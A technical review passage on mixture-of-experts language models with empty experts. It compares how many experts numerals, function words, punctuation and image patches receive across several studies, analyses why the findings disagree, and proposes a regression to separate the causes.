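Left alone, a model makes little use of its empty experts, according to the Meituan LongCat Team (2025), in *LongCat-Flash Technical Report*. Developers therefore set a target for how often tokens choose them. The simplest target is equal use of every expert, working or empty. With $K$ slots, $N$ working experts and $M$ empty ones, the average layer fanout is then

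$$K \cdot \frac{N}{N+M}.$$

Kilian, Mkrtchyan and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity*. They choose $M$ to get the average they want and add a term to the training loss that penalizes unequal use. Jin, Zhu and colleagues use a similar penalty with an extra weight, $\tau$, that shifts tokens towards one type of expert or the other. In their largest model $\tau$ is 0.75, which implies an average of $2 \times \frac{0.75 \times 16}{0.75 \times 16 + 4} = 1.5$ working experts per token.

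LongCat-Flash instead adapts the bias method of Wang and colleagues, applying it only to the working experts. After each training step, the bias of expert $i$ changes by

$$\Delta b_i = \frac{\mu}{12}\left(\frac{8}{512} - \frac{T_i}{T}\right),$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens, out of $T$ in the batch, that the expert processed, and $\mu$ sets the speed of adjustment. The target for each working expert is one token in 64. When all 512 reach it, the average token has 8 of them, and the other 4 of its 12 slots must be empty.

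| Model | Working experts per layer | Empty experts per layer | Slots | Target average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoE++, 7 billion parameters | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| LongCat-Flash | 512 | 256 | 12 | 8 |
| Kilian and colleagues, main model | 64 | 64 | 8 | 4 |

The developers thus set the average number of experts per token, and the model only distributes them among tokens. As with Expert Threshold routing, a high count means that a token ranks high relative to the other tokens in the training text.

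### Verbs above word fragments in MoE++

Jin, Zhu and colleagues counted the working experts used per token in their 7-billion-parameter model, on just over 60,000 tokens, and averaged the counts over all 24 layers. The maximum is 2 per layer.

| Kind of token | Average layer fanout | Average total fanout |
|---|---|---|
| The verb "touch" | 1.77 | 42.5 |
| Most nouns | 1.5 to 1.7 | 36 to 41 |
| Word fragments such as "pper" and "ather" | usually below 1.5 | usually below 36 |

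They suggest that verbs get many experts because they often carry "rich semantic information", and that fragments get few because they mean little. They do not report counts for numerals, operators, program code, punctuation or function words. The paper mentions commas only in its introduction, as an example of tokens that might need just one expert.

The ranking of nouns and verbs agrees with Yue and colleagues, who found that both get more experts than conjunctions and punctuation. The low counts for word fragments conflict with two other studies. Huang and colleagues found mostly fragments among the tokens with the most experts, and *ProbMoE* lists "ons" and "eli" in its top group.

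The sample is too small to settle this. Jin, Zhu and colleagues give the vocabulary size as 65,536, so the average item occurred less than once in the sample. They don't say how often "touch" occurred. Suppose it occurred once and each slot had a three-in-four chance of going to a working expert. The average over 24 layers would then typically differ from 1.5 by about 0.12, and among thousands of words some would reach 1.77 by chance. An average for all verbs would be much more reliable than one for a single verb, but the paper doesn't include it.

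The comparison of whole tasks is also hard to interpret. Jin, Zhu and colleagues write that simpler tasks do not necessarily use fewer working experts. But in their example, a set of science questions, the harder version uses more experts than the easier one, as we would expect if simpler tasks did use fewer. They also found that the model uses the zero experts more often on simpler tasks.

### Numbers and function words together in LongCat-Flash

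LongCat-Flash has 28 layers. It activates between 18.6 billion parameters per token, with no working experts, and 31.3 billion, with 12 in every layer. Total fanout can therefore range from 0 to 336, with an average of about 224. During training, the average in every layer settled within 1% of the target after about 20 billion tokens.

The counts vary a lot around that average, with a standard deviation of about 3 experts. If each of the 12 slots were filled at random, with probability 2/3 of getting a working expert, the standard deviation would be $\sqrt{12 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 1.6$. If every token got either all 12 or none, it would be about 5.7. The router therefore separates tokens much more than chance would, but not into two extreme groups.

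The LongCat team coloured the tokens in four passages by how many working experts each token got in the first and last layers. The passages are an English text about language models, school mathematics problems, a sorting program and a Chinese text about the Big Bang. In the first layer, numbers, punctuation and function words such as articles, conjunctions and prepositions consistently got fewer experts.

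This supports Sun and colleagues' finding that function words have low counts, but contradicts their finding that numbers have the highest. The type of problem can't explain the difference, because the LongCat passage is in the style of GSM8K, with the same double angle brackets around its calculations. The numbers themselves are not quite comparable, though, since LongCat-Flash splits them into single digits, so "48" would be two tokens.

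Average counts on benchmarks show the same pattern. The LongCat team found that English tokens consistently get more experts than Chinese or mathematical ones. This matches the low count for GSM8K in *ProbMoE*, although Zhao and colleagues compared GSM8K with law and translation. The LongCat team shows the coloured passage of program code but doesn't say which tokens got many experts or discuss operators.

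#### One layer out of 28

The finding about numbers comes from the first layer, which contributes at most 12 to a total fanout of up to 336, so a digit with few experts there could still have an above-average total. The pattern is weaker in the last layer, where the team's only example is that tokens just before a punctuation mark in the Chinese passage tend to get fewer experts.

The team suggests that early layers assign experts according to the token itself, and later layers according to how hard the next token is to predict. The first part is plausible because the hidden state has been through very little attention in the early layers. If it is right, the low counts reflect what the router has learned about digits in general, whether a digit is part of a calculation or a date. The second part needs a comparison with the loss, which the team doesn't report. Punctuation may be easy to predict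 after some words, but often the writer could just as well have continued the sentence.

### Text above images in the work of Kilian and colleagues

Kilian and colleagues converted ordinary Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters to mixture-of-experts models with 64 working experts per layer. They trained these models on text and images together. An image enters the model as a series of tokens, each representing a small patch.

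All the empty experts in a layer share one score, which works as a threshold. If a token has eight slots and three working experts score above the threshold, those three run and empty experts fill the other five slots. If ten score above it, the eight with the highest scores run. The router computes the threshold from the hidden state, so it changes from token to token, as in the LD-MoLE method for fine-tuning.

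In the version with the most empty experts, tokens have 12 slots and a target average of 2 working experts. Image tokens filled 4% of their slots with working experts and text tokens 19%, or about 0.5 and 2.3 experts per layer. Although images supplied 74% of the tokens, they used only 36% of the expert computation. (The paper's main text gives slightly different figures, including 78% for the images' share of tokens and 22% for the slots that text fills with working experts.)

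A penalty can leave the average number of working experts per token far from the target. Together, these figures imply an average of about 0.95, less than half the target. Kilian and colleagues describe the target as a soft constraint, and the text and images they measured may have differed from the training data.

#### Maps of single tokens

Kilian and colleagues show maps of individual tokens, in which brighter tokens have more working experts. They report that punctuation, predictable continuations and control sequences (formatting marks that structure the input) get fewer working experts than "information-dense" text. They don't mention numerals, operators, code or function words, and they give no averages for any kind of text token.

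They also don't measure information separately from the counts. Their introduction lists punctuation, boilerplate and predictable continuations as examples of low-information input before presenting any results. The loss on each token would show whether the continuations with few experts were the predictable ones.

In one comparison, the model received the same image with two different instructions. When vaguely instructed to answer in a single word, it spread the working experts broadly over the image. When instructed to mark out particular objects, it used fewer experts overall and concentrated them on the relevant regions. The patches were identical, so the difference must come from the context. However, this is a single illustrated example, and it concerns image patches rather than words. A similar comparison for "48" would be very useful.

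In another map, earlier layers used more experts on text and on meaningful parts of the image, while the last layer spread experts over the whole image and used fewer on text.

#### All or nothing

With many empty experts, the counts became close to a yes-or-no decision. In the version with 12 slots, more than 60% of tokens got no working expert. An average of 2.3 for text may therefore combine many tokens with no working experts and some with far more than two.

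Copy experts made this worse. When a token uses both working and copy experts, the copied input dilutes the working experts' output, so the model does better by choosing only one type. Kilian and colleagues abandoned copy experts partly for this reason. LongCat-Flash also uses copy experts, but its number of working experts per token has a standard deviation of 3, well below the 5.7 that all-or-nothing choices would give.

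Moderate use of zero experts did help. The larger model was tested with a varying count and a fixed count, both averaging four working experts per token. On reading text in images, it scored 87.2 when the count could vary from 0 to 8 and 85.9 when it was always 4. On general questions about images, the scores were 71.2 and 70.6. When more than about half the slots were empty, the training loss kept improving but benchmark scores fell. So a varying count can be useful, but these tests don't show which text tokens benefited.

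### Importance by definition in AnyExperts

*AnyExperts* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for text, images, video and sound that gives more experts to tokens of greater "semantic importance". An importance score sets the number of experts, so this pattern is not direct support for the idea that experts go to meaningful tokens.

A small network reads each token's hidden state and produces a score $w_t$ between 0 and 1. The number of slots is then

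$$K_t = 8 + (12 - 8)\,w_t.$$

A token with a score near 0 gets 8 expert slots, and one with a score near 1 gets 12. At most about 20% of a token's slots can go to "virtual" experts, which copy their input. A token with a score near 0 therefore has at most 8 working experts, while one with a score near 1 has at least 9 or 10. The score also slightly raises the router's preference for working experts over virtual ones. Whatever the score measures, tokens with high scores must get more working experts.

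The small network learns together with the rest of the model, without labels for which tokens are important. Its main training signal comes from two small adjustments: the model multiplies each hidden state by $1 + 0.01\,w_t$ and changes the router's scores by up to 1%. Training raises $w_t$ where these adjustments improve predictions, while a penalty on $w_t^2$ keeps it low for most tokens. The number of slots, like the threshold comparison in Expert Threshold routing, gives almost no training signal. The score $w_t$ therefore measures where a slightly larger hidden state or slightly different routing helps, which is not obviously the same as meaning or the need for more experts.

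Gao and colleagues illustrate the score with coloured images in which it is high on a man playing a guitar and on areas containing text, and low on blank areas. Nobody trained the network to pick these things out, so the images show something about what it learned. But it is circular to call the score semantic importance and then count the extra experts as evidence that important content gets more experts. The paper has no counts for numerals, operators, code, punctuation or function words. It names entities and descriptive phrases as examples of informative text, but doesn't report their scores.

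Its performance tests avoid the circularity because they compare answers rather than scores. When Gao and colleagues removed the score's effect on the router's preferences, accuracy fell from 70.9 to 69.9 on language tasks and from 46.3 to 42.4 on video. Reducing the average number of experts from 8 to 4.8 barely affected performance on questions about images and video, but performance on language tasks got noticeably worse below about 7. This suggests that performance on text depends more on the experts than performance on images does, which is consistent with the allocation Kilian and colleagues found. These results don't distinguish between kinds of text token.

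The other models in this group have no separate importance score, so their expert counts can reveal something the design did not settle in advance. Explanations of those counts can still be circular. Zeng and colleagues start from the intuition that "semantic tokens" deserve more experts, but their token-level evidence is a picture of the counts for one question. The LongCat team says its model gives more computation to tokens of greater contextual importance, but does not measure importance independently. In one of its mathematics problems, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white fibre. Changing the 2 to a 4 would change the answer from 3 to 6, so the digit is important in the ordinary sense, even though numbers are among the tokens that get fewer experts in the first layer.

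## Why the studies disagree about numbers

The table compares what the studies found for six kinds of token. "High" and "low" are relative to other tokens in the same model.

| Study | Routing rule | Training text | Unit of analysis | Numerals | Operators | Identifiers or keywords | Function words | Punctuation | Whitespace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Expert Threshold | Educational web pages | Single passages | High | High | High | Low | Low in the appendix, high in a caption | Low |
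| Huang and colleagues | Top-p | Web pages, code, papers, books | Average per vocabulary item | not reported | not reported | not reported | Low | not reported | not reported |
| Yue and colleagues | Learned count | Qwen's original mixture | Average per part of speech | not reported | not reported | not reported | Low (conjunctions) | Low | not reported |
| Wang, Zhu and Chen | ReLU | Web pages, code, papers, books | Average per vocabulary item | not reported | not reported | not reported | Low ("the") | not reported | Low |
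| Song and colleagues | ReLU | Web pages, code and other text | Average per vocabulary item | Low | not reported | Low (keywords) | High (pronouns) | not reported | not reported |
| *ProbMoE* | Cutoff at zero, with limits | OLMoE's original mixture, then one task | Average per vocabulary item | Low | not reported | not reported | not reported | High | High (newline) |
| LongCat team | Empty experts | Large general mixture | Single passages, first layer | Low | not reported | not reported | Low | Low | not reported |
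| Kilian and colleagues | Empty experts | Text and images | Single passages | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | Low | not reported |

Only four of these studies report on numerals. Sun and colleagues found high expert counts for them, and the other three found low ones. Sun and colleagues also disagree with Song and colleagues about keywords, but no other study reports on operators. The studies agree most about function words, which have low counts everywhere except for BlockFFN's pronouns.

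One model's result for numbers therefore differs from that of the other three. The four models have different routing rules, training text and tokenisers (the programs that divide text into tokens), and the researchers measured the number of experts per token in different ways. Any of these differences could change the result.

### The rules count different things

In a layer with four experts, token A's router logits might be high for one expert and low for the rest, while token B's are the same for all four.

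| Token | Router logits | Top-p with a threshold of 0.4 | Cutoff of 0 | Cutoff of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, −2, −2, −2 | 1 expert | 1 expert | 1 expert |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 experts | 4 experts | 0 experts |

Top-p adds experts until their combined probability reaches 0.4, so token A gets one expert, with a probability of 0.98, and token B gets two, with 0.25 each. All of B's logits are above 0 and none are above 2, so a cutoff of 0 selects all of its experts and a cutoff of 2 selects none. With the same logits, B therefore gets more experts than A under top-p and the cutoff of 0, but fewer under the cutoff of 2.

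A cutoff of 0 is the ReLU rule, and *ProbMoE* uses the same cutoff within its limits. A cutoff of 2 for every expert is a simple version of Expert Threshold (ET) routing, in which each expert's cutoff is set high enough to exclude about 15 out of 16 training tokens. If numbers have logits like A's and pronouns have logits like B's, ET will give more experts to numbers and BlockFFN will give more to pronouns, which matches the table. Shihab and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own model, whose router spread its weights more evenly for function words than for code and mathematics.

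The example keeps the logits fixed, but a real model learns its logits under its own rule, and that rule can affect what it learns. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) studied models that reuse the same layers a varying number of times per token, and found that when a model decides how many times to reuse them strongly affected which tokens got more computation. To isolate the effect of the counting rule, researchers could save the logits from one trained model and apply each rule to them. This would show directly, without new training, whether numbers and pronouns change places.

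Unlike ET, BlockFFN also doesn't require its experts to process similar numbers of tokens. Song and colleagues left out the usual load-balancing loss because adding it raised perplexity from 14.88 to 15.26. A BlockFFN expert can therefore run on almost all tokens in ordinary prose, and a few such experts would raise the counts for pronouns but not for digits. ET's routed experts can't do this, because each must process close to one token in sixteen. ET's shared expert can, but it isn't included in the count.

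The routing rule probably isn't the whole explanation. LongCat-Flash also has a target share of tokens for each working expert, yet its digits have low expert counts, at least in the first layer.

### How tokenisers split numbers and names

A number can be one token in one model and several in another. *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023) found that GPT-2's tokeniser has a separate token for every whole number up to 521, but for only 916 of the first 10,000. According to *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024), GPT-4 and Llama 3 split long numbers into groups of up to three digits. Nanochat, the codebase behind the ET models, uses groups of up to two, which saves space in a small vocabulary.

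| Tokeniser | "48" | "2164" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Llama 3 | 48 | 216, 4 |
| Nanochat | 48 | 21, 64 |
| Llama 2 and LongCat-Flash | 4, 8 | 2, 1, 6, 4 |

Sun and colleagues report a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, the same size as in the October 2025 version described in *Nanochat Tokenizer*, so their models presumably follow the two-digit rule.

Splitting numbers into digits matters because all the studies count experts per token, not per number. Suppose each digit gets 5 working experts in LongCat-Flash's first layer, where the average is 8. Each digit would then be below average, but "48" would get 10 in total, more than an average single-token word. This doesn't apply to "16" in *ProbMoE*, which is a single token with a low count.

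Nanochat's tokeniser also usually joins a word to the space before it, but never does this with a number. In "to 48 friends", the space before "48" is therefore a separate token, and the model has to predict the number at that token. Some other tokenisers, including GPT-2's, can join the space and the number into one token. If the space has a low count in ET and "48" has a high one, part of the difference comes from how the tokeniser splits the text.

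Sun and colleagues contradict themselves about punctuation, and the tokenizer's rule for it could explain some of the contradiction. In Nanochat, a full stop at the end of a line can form a single token with the line break. GSM8K solutions put each step on a new line, so many of their sentences end with this combined token. It could have a high expert count, as the caption reports for sentence boundaries, while commas and full stops within a line have low counts.

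Names in code vary even more than numbers. Nanochat splits a name like `num_friends` into "num" and "_friends", and may split these pieces further. But many names in HumanEval are ordinary English words, such as "numbers", which also appear in the task description. We could compare the same token in the description and in the code to find out whether it gets more experts because it is an identifier.

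### Frequency in the training text

Rarer tokens tended to get more experts in three of the models covered above: ReMoE, OLMoE with ProbMoE's router, and the models that Zhuang and colleagues fine-tuned. Any comparison between kinds of token is therefore partly a comparison between common and rare tokens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), a study of how predictions develop from layer to layer, notes that determiners such as "the", prepositions and punctuation are mostly high-frequency tokens. The low expert counts for these tokens in several of the studies may reflect their frequency more than their grammar or meaning.

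Frequency may also explain the disagreement about keywords. BlockFFN's training text included StarCoder, a large collection of program code, so Python keywords were common. They were much rarer in the educational web pages that Sun and colleagues used to train ET. Keywords get few experts in BlockFFN and many in ET, as we would expect if rare tokens get more experts.

Token frequency explains expert counts less well for numbers. Nanochat splits numbers into groups of at most two digits, so 110 tokens (ten single digits and a hundred pairs) cover all numbers written in ordinary digits. The "48" in "48 friends" is the same token as the second half of "1948". If 1% of the training tokens are numbers, an average number token makes up about one in 11,000 tokens, six times the share of an average item in the vocabulary. A word like "clips" is probably rarer than "48", so it should get more experts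 if only frequency matters. But Sun and colleagues found that numbers and operators consistently had the highest expert counts.

The result for the rare marker "<<" is more likely to be a frequency effect. Frequency also fits the low counts for digits in BlockFFN, LongCat-Flash and *ProbMoE*, because digits are common in nearly any large collection of text. It doesn't fit the counts for pronouns in BlockFFN or the newline in *ProbMoE*. Frequency probably explains part of the pattern in most of these models, but it doesn't explain all the results for any of them.

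### Position and unfamiliar text

Sun and colleagues trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, while a GSM8K problem and its solution usually take up at most a few hundred. If they ran each passage on its own, all its tokens were near the start of the sequence, where ET models use somewhat more experts than usual.

The position effect can't explain why "48" gets more experts than the "to" just before it. It could distort comparisons between the beginning and end of a passage. But the effect is weaker later in a passage, and most of the numbers in a GSM8K passage are in the solution, which comes after the problem. Correcting for position would therefore probably raise the numbers' expert counts slightly relative to the rest, which would strengthen Sun and colleagues' observation.

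Unfamiliar text is a more serious problem, because the ET thresholds don't adjust to the passage. The hidden states in a passage full of notes like `<<48/2=24>>` may be unusual enough to exceed many thresholds for reasons unrelated to numbers. Song et al. and Huang et al. largely avoided this problem by measuring expert counts on text similar to their models' training data.

The existing passages can help test whether the bracketed notes cause the high counts, because the first "48/2" in the problem about clips comes before any note. If its counts are also high, the notes can't be the cause. If only the copy inside the brackets has high counts, the unusual format is a likely explanation. Another test would be to count the experts for "48" in ordinary web pages, where the text matches the training data.

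### Averages over all contexts and counts in one passage

A passage of arithmetic and an average per vocabulary item can give opposite results for numbers in the same model. The passage shows only how the model treats numbers in arithmetic, while the average also covers their other uses, such as dates, prices and page references.

Suppose that a model gives a digit three experts per layer inside a calculation and one everywhere else, and gives "the" 1.2 experts in all contexts. If 2% of a digit's occurrences are in calculations, its average is

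$$0.02 \times 3 + 0.98 \times 1 = 1.04.$$

Digits would rank below "the" in a table of average expert counts but get two and a half times as many experts in a maths problem. The low counts for numbers reported by Song and colleagues and the high counts reported by Sun and colleagues could then both be correct.

Some evidence suggests that this is not the full explanation. The LongCat team also looked at single passages, including maths problems in the GSM8K format, and found low expert counts for numbers. In *ProbMoE*, GSM8K used fewer experts per token than law or translation, although the numbers in GSM8K appear in calculations, not as dates.

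However, the LongCat team's result comes from the first layer, where an ET model has no routed experts, so the two results cover different parts of the network. Both models could use few experts for numbers in the earliest layers and many in later ones, after attention has brought in the rest of the calculation. Total counts over all 28 layers of LongCat-Flash would show whether that model does this.

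### What chance would produce

Some tokens would have high totals in an ET model even if the counts were unrelated to the text. Suppose that each of the 16 experts in a layer runs for a token with probability 1/16, independently of the others. With $L$ routed layers, total fanout then has a mean of $L$ and a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{16L \times \tfrac{1}{16} \times \tfrac{15}{16}} = \sqrt{\tfrac{15}{16}L}.$$

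| Model | Routed layers | Mean total fanout | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller ET model | 11 | 11 | 3.2 |
| Larger ET model | 19 | 19 | 4.2 |

In the smaller model, the total follows a binomial distribution with 176 trials, one for each expert in each routed layer. The probability of a total of 17 or more, which is over one and a half times the average, is 5.0%, so about ten tokens in a 200-token passage would reach 17 by chance. There is an even chance that at least one token would reach 21, nearly twice the average. Such tokens would look very dark in a coloured passage.

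A single dark token is therefore weak evidence, but chance is unlikely to explain high counts across a whole class of tokens. If 30 of the 200 tokens are numbers, chance would give their average total a standard deviation of only $3.2/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.6$. An average of 15 for numbers would be almost seven standard deviations above the mean. If Sun and colleagues are right that numbers "consistently" have the highest counts, something other than chance must be responsible.

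The calculation treats tokens as independent, but they aren't. The five occurrences of "48" in the clips problem start with the same vector and share much of their context, so they probably use similar experts. This makes five dark copies of one number weaker evidence than five different dark numbers.

The spread of the counts would also be informative. In LongCat-Flash, it was almost twice what random choices would give. If total fanout in the smaller ET model had a standard deviation close to 3.2, there would be little sign of consistent differences between tokens. A much larger value would mean that some tokens get many experts in layer after layer. Sun and colleagues don't report the standard deviation, although they could calculate it from the counts they already have.

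### The missing regression

A regression could separate most of these explanations by estimating the effect of each one while holding the others fixed. For every token $t$ in a large sample of text, it would model total fanout as

$$F_t = \beta_{c(t)} + \gamma \log f_t + g(s_t) + \eta\, \ell_t + u_{d(t)} + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $c(t)$ is the token's class, such as numeral or function word, and $f_t$ is its frequency in the model's own training text. The function $g$ is a smooth curve that models the effect of the position $s_t$, and $\ell_t$ is the loss on the next token. The term $u_{d(t)}$ accounts for differences between documents, so that numbers don't seem to have unusually high counts just because they appear in a maths problem where counts are high throughout. The remaining variation is $\varepsilon_t$.

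The main result would be the difference between $\beta$ for numerals and $\beta$ for function words. If the difference is 4 in the smaller ET model, a numeral gets about four more experts in total than a function word with the same frequency, position and loss in the same document. If it is near zero, the high counts on numbers come from the other terms. The comparison only works if numerals and function words overlap enough in frequency. Content words would be a useful second comparison group, because many of them are as rare as numerals.

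#### Sorting the tokens

Researchers have to assign each token to a class by a fixed rule, preferably before seeing any counts. *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds* (2026) provides simple rules from an unrelated analysis of a Qwen model. The rules first separate tokens containing only punctuation, symbols or whitespace, then numbers, then function words from a list of 101. The remaining alphabetic tokens are content words.

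These rules would need changes. They put "=", the comma and the space in the same class, although Sun and colleagues reported high counts for "=" and low counts for whitespace. They would also count fragments like "ons" as content words. For program code, Python's parser could mark which tokens belong to keywords, variable names and operators.

The regression could include a separate term for each vocabulary item to measure the effect of a number's role rather than its class. It would then compare "48" only with other occurrences of "48", such as one in a calculation with one in a date, so the token's identity and frequency would be the same.

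#### The problem with loss

Loss is the hardest control to interpret. Loss affects the number of experts, but if extra experts improve a prediction, they also lower the loss. Controlling for loss could then hide part of the difference between numerals and function words. One solution is to take the loss $\ell_t$ from a different model trained on the same text, such as the model without routing that Sun and colleagues trained. The analysis should also report the result without controlling for loss.

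Loss is only a rough measure of how much computation a token needs, because some outcomes, such as a coin toss, are hard to predict no matter how much computation is used. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* avoids this problem by using artificial tasks whose difficulty the researchers set. The model's computation could come to match difficulty without explicit instruction, but this didn't guarantee that the model would solve new kinds of cases. Similar arithmetic tasks of adjustable difficulty would be a useful addition to a regression on natural text.

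#### Several training runs

The regression needs several models trained with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and often the order of the data. Millions of tokens from one model can give a very precise estimate of what that model does, but the result may not hold for another run. The stability Sun and colleagues found between stages of training was within a single run, so it doesn't show whether numbers would have high expert counts in a model trained from a different seed.

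Retraining the smaller model takes little compute by current standards: about $6 \times 195 \text{ million} \times 10 \text{ billion} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, using the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per active parameter per training token. A university group could train five or ten copies and see how much the difference between numerals and function words varies from copy to copy.

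#### The nearest existing study

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have run this regression on expert counts. The closest is *What Does a Token Cost?* (October 2026), which measured how large a model must be to reproduce each part of a text. It ran models of different sizes on known reference texts, ranked the parts by the model size they required, and used a regression to predict this ranking from the presence of digits and operators, word length, frequency and position.

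These features together explained only 2.5 to 3.2% of the variation. Longer words needed slightly larger models on average, while parts containing digits, operators or punctuation needed slightly smaller ones. This doesn't support the idea that numbers generally need more computation. But the average covers all the digits in the texts, most of which may be easy to reproduce, such as those in a number copied from an earlier sentence.

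The results also can't be used directly to predict expert counts, because the two measures refer to different positions. *What Does a Token Cost?* measured how hard it is to produce a token, which depends on the computation at the position before it. In "48/2=24", the difficulty of producing "24" relates to the experts that run for "=", whereas the fanout of "24" counts the experts that run once the answer is in the text. A regression on fanout could account for this by including the class of the next token as well as the current one. If the extra experts help with arithmetic, "=" should get more of them before a result the model has to calculate than before one it can copy.

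## What an expert count can show about the model's computation

If such a regression showed that the model uses many more experts for numerals than for function words, it would establish that the model does more feed-forward computation at numerals. Counting experts can't show whether the extra computation affects the model's predictions.

### How much an extra expert adds

The extra arithmetic is smaller than the expert counts suggest. In Sun and colleagues' smaller model, about 380 million parameters are idle for an average token. Nearly all of these are in the 15 idle experts in each of 11 layers, so one expert has about 2.3 million parameters. A token with a total fanout of 21 uses ten more experts than the average token, which adds about 23 million parameters, or 12%, to the usual 195 million. The count also leaves out attention, which takes more arithmetic late in a long text because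 there are more earlier positions to process.

More arithmetic need not mean a larger change in the hidden state. In this invented example, the hidden state has only two entries, "the" gets one expert and "48" gets three:

| Token | Expert | Gate value | Expert's output | Gate value × output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 0.8 | (3, 4) | (2.4, 3.2) |
| 48 | 2 | 0.3 | (4, 3) | (1.2, 0.9) |
| 48 | 3 | 0.3 | (−4, 3) | (−1.2, 0.9) |
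| 48 | 4 | 0.2 | (0, −5) | (0, −1.0) |

Every expert's output has length 5, and the gate values for each token add up to 0.8. The layer changes the hidden state of "the" by a vector of length 4.0. For "48", the three vectors largely cancel and add up to (0, 0.8), which has length 0.8. The layer therefore uses three times as much routed computation on "48" as on "the", but changes its hidden state by a fifth as much.

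This much cancellation would be unusual in a real model, because hidden states have hundreds or thousands of entries, and unrelated directions in such a space are nearly at right angles. But even at right angles, the three vectors for "48" would add up to a length of only $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 1.5^2 + 1.0^2} \approx 2.3$.

An expert can also run and output almost nothing. For this reason Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, measured an expert's activity on a token by the length of its output times its gate value, instead of by whether the router selected it. To compare tokens, we could use the length of the whole sum,

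$$\Big\| \sum_i z_{t,i}\, p_{t,i}\, E_i(x_t) \Big\|,$$

which also allows for cancellation. Sun and colleagues' model computes this sum at every layer anyway, so a second set of coloured passages would cost almost nothing.

The sum still leaves out the shared expert, whose contribution can vary too. In *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Chen and Yao (2026) studied a Qwen model whose shared expert has a learned gate. The gate averaged between 0.15 and 0.18, depending on the type of attention in the layer, but reached 0.41 in the last layer.

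#### From the hidden state to the prediction

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, removed single experts at single token positions and measured how the hidden state and the prediction changed. They used Wikipedia text and three models with fixed top-k routing. In OLMoE, removing one expert changed the layer's output by an average of 0.0041 in the first layer and 0.1697 in the last, about 41 times as much, although total fanout counts one expert in either layer equally.

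The effect on the loss also varied widely between layers. When they removed seven of a token's eight experts from one of the earlier layers they tested, the average loss rose by less than 0.083, which raised perplexity by less than 9%. In the last layer, removing two experts raised the loss by 0.155, and removing seven raised it by 0.431.

In OLMoE, *ProbMoE* found fewer experts for numerals than for punctuation. If the difference comes mostly from the early layers, it may hardly affect the predictions. But Engmann and colleagues removed experts from one layer at a time, and small effects in many layers could add up. They also averaged over all kinds of tokens, so numerals could be more sensitive than most.

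### The token read and the token predicted

At each position, a language model reads one token and predicts the next. Researchers label an expert count with the token the model reads, but the experts at that position also help with the prediction. In the GSM8K note `<<48/2=24>>`, the two line up as follows:

| Token read | Token predicted |
|---|---|
| 48 | / |
| / | 2 |
| 2 | = |
| = | 24 |
| 24 | >> |

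The model has to divide 48 by 2 only in the row for "=", so a high expert count there may come more from predicting "24" than from any richness of meaning in the equals sign.

Studies of ordinary models without routing support this. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested how much of Llama-3-8B's computation they could remove before it failed at sums such as 42 + 20 − 15. In the first 15 of its 32 layers, they replaced each token's hidden state with an average over many problems that had the same token in that position. This kept general information, such as that the text is a sum, but removed all information about the other numbers. In the next two layers, only the last token could receive information from the others. After that, each token received almost no information from the others.

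On additions of three numbers, this reduced model still solved 99.5% of the problems that the full model could solve. The earlier positions therefore don't need to calculate anything from the particular numbers. They can pass them to the last position, which does the calculation. For divisions written like "48/2=", where the last token is the equals sign, the reduced model solved 88.7% of the problems that the full model could.

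Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found nearly the same boundary by a different method. Yan copied the last position's hidden state from one addition problem into another and checked which problem's answer the model gave. Copying never transferred the answer at any layer up to the 16th and always did at later layers. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tested every layer and position for information about the answer, then likewise looked for arithmetic neurons only at the final token and from layer 16 on.

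These results come from bare calculations. When Mamidanna and colleagues gave their reduced model short word problems about cookies, it solved at most 2% of the problems that the full model could solve, and it did no better on short Python programs. GSM8K passages contain both stories and calculations, so some of the computation may happen at the token positions in the story.

#### Two equals signs in one solution

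GSM8K solutions allow a simple test because each calculation appears twice, as in `48/2 = <<48/2=24>>24`. The first equals sign comes before the opening marker `<<`, and the second comes before a result that the model has to calculate, which the final "24" only copies. If the upcoming answer raises the count, the second equals sign should get more experts than the first. The first has a space before it, which may make it a different token in Nanochat's vocabulary, so the test would need many calculations and a comparison with other signs preceded by a space.

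Some of Sun and colleagues' observations don't fit this explanation. They reported high counts for "48", but the next token after "48" in a calculation is usually an operator or an equals sign, not a result. One caption also lists numerical results among the tokens with more experts. After the "24" inside the brackets, the next token is almost certainly ">>", so the model has nothing left to calculate there. The extra experts could still be useful if they prepare the number for later positions, such as the one that adds 48 and 24.

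These small models also may not be able to do the calculations at all, since they saw little worked arithmetic in training. If the expert count at "=" is just as high before wrong results as before right ones, the extra experts may have little to do with successful calculation.

Where the calculation takes place also depends on the tokeniser. Yan's problems ended with a space after the equals sign, so the model produced the answer at a whitespace token. Nanochat's tokeniser would also make the space in "= 24" a separate token. The model has to produce the result at that space, so a reader who saw a low expert count there might wrongly think that nothing important happens at that position.

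### Extra steps between words in an earlier model

Networks that vary how much they compute for each input are older than today's language models. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) used recurrent networks, which read a text one piece at a time and update an internal state after each piece. The network learned how many times to repeat the update for each piece, with a penalty for each extra step.

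One of these networks processed Wikipedia text character by character. It took extra steps at the spaces between words, and even more at commas and full stops. This pattern is almost the reverse of a ranking by meaning, and resembles the high expert counts for newlines and punctuation in *ProbMoE*. Graves suggested that the network used the extra steps to predict the next word, clause or sentence.

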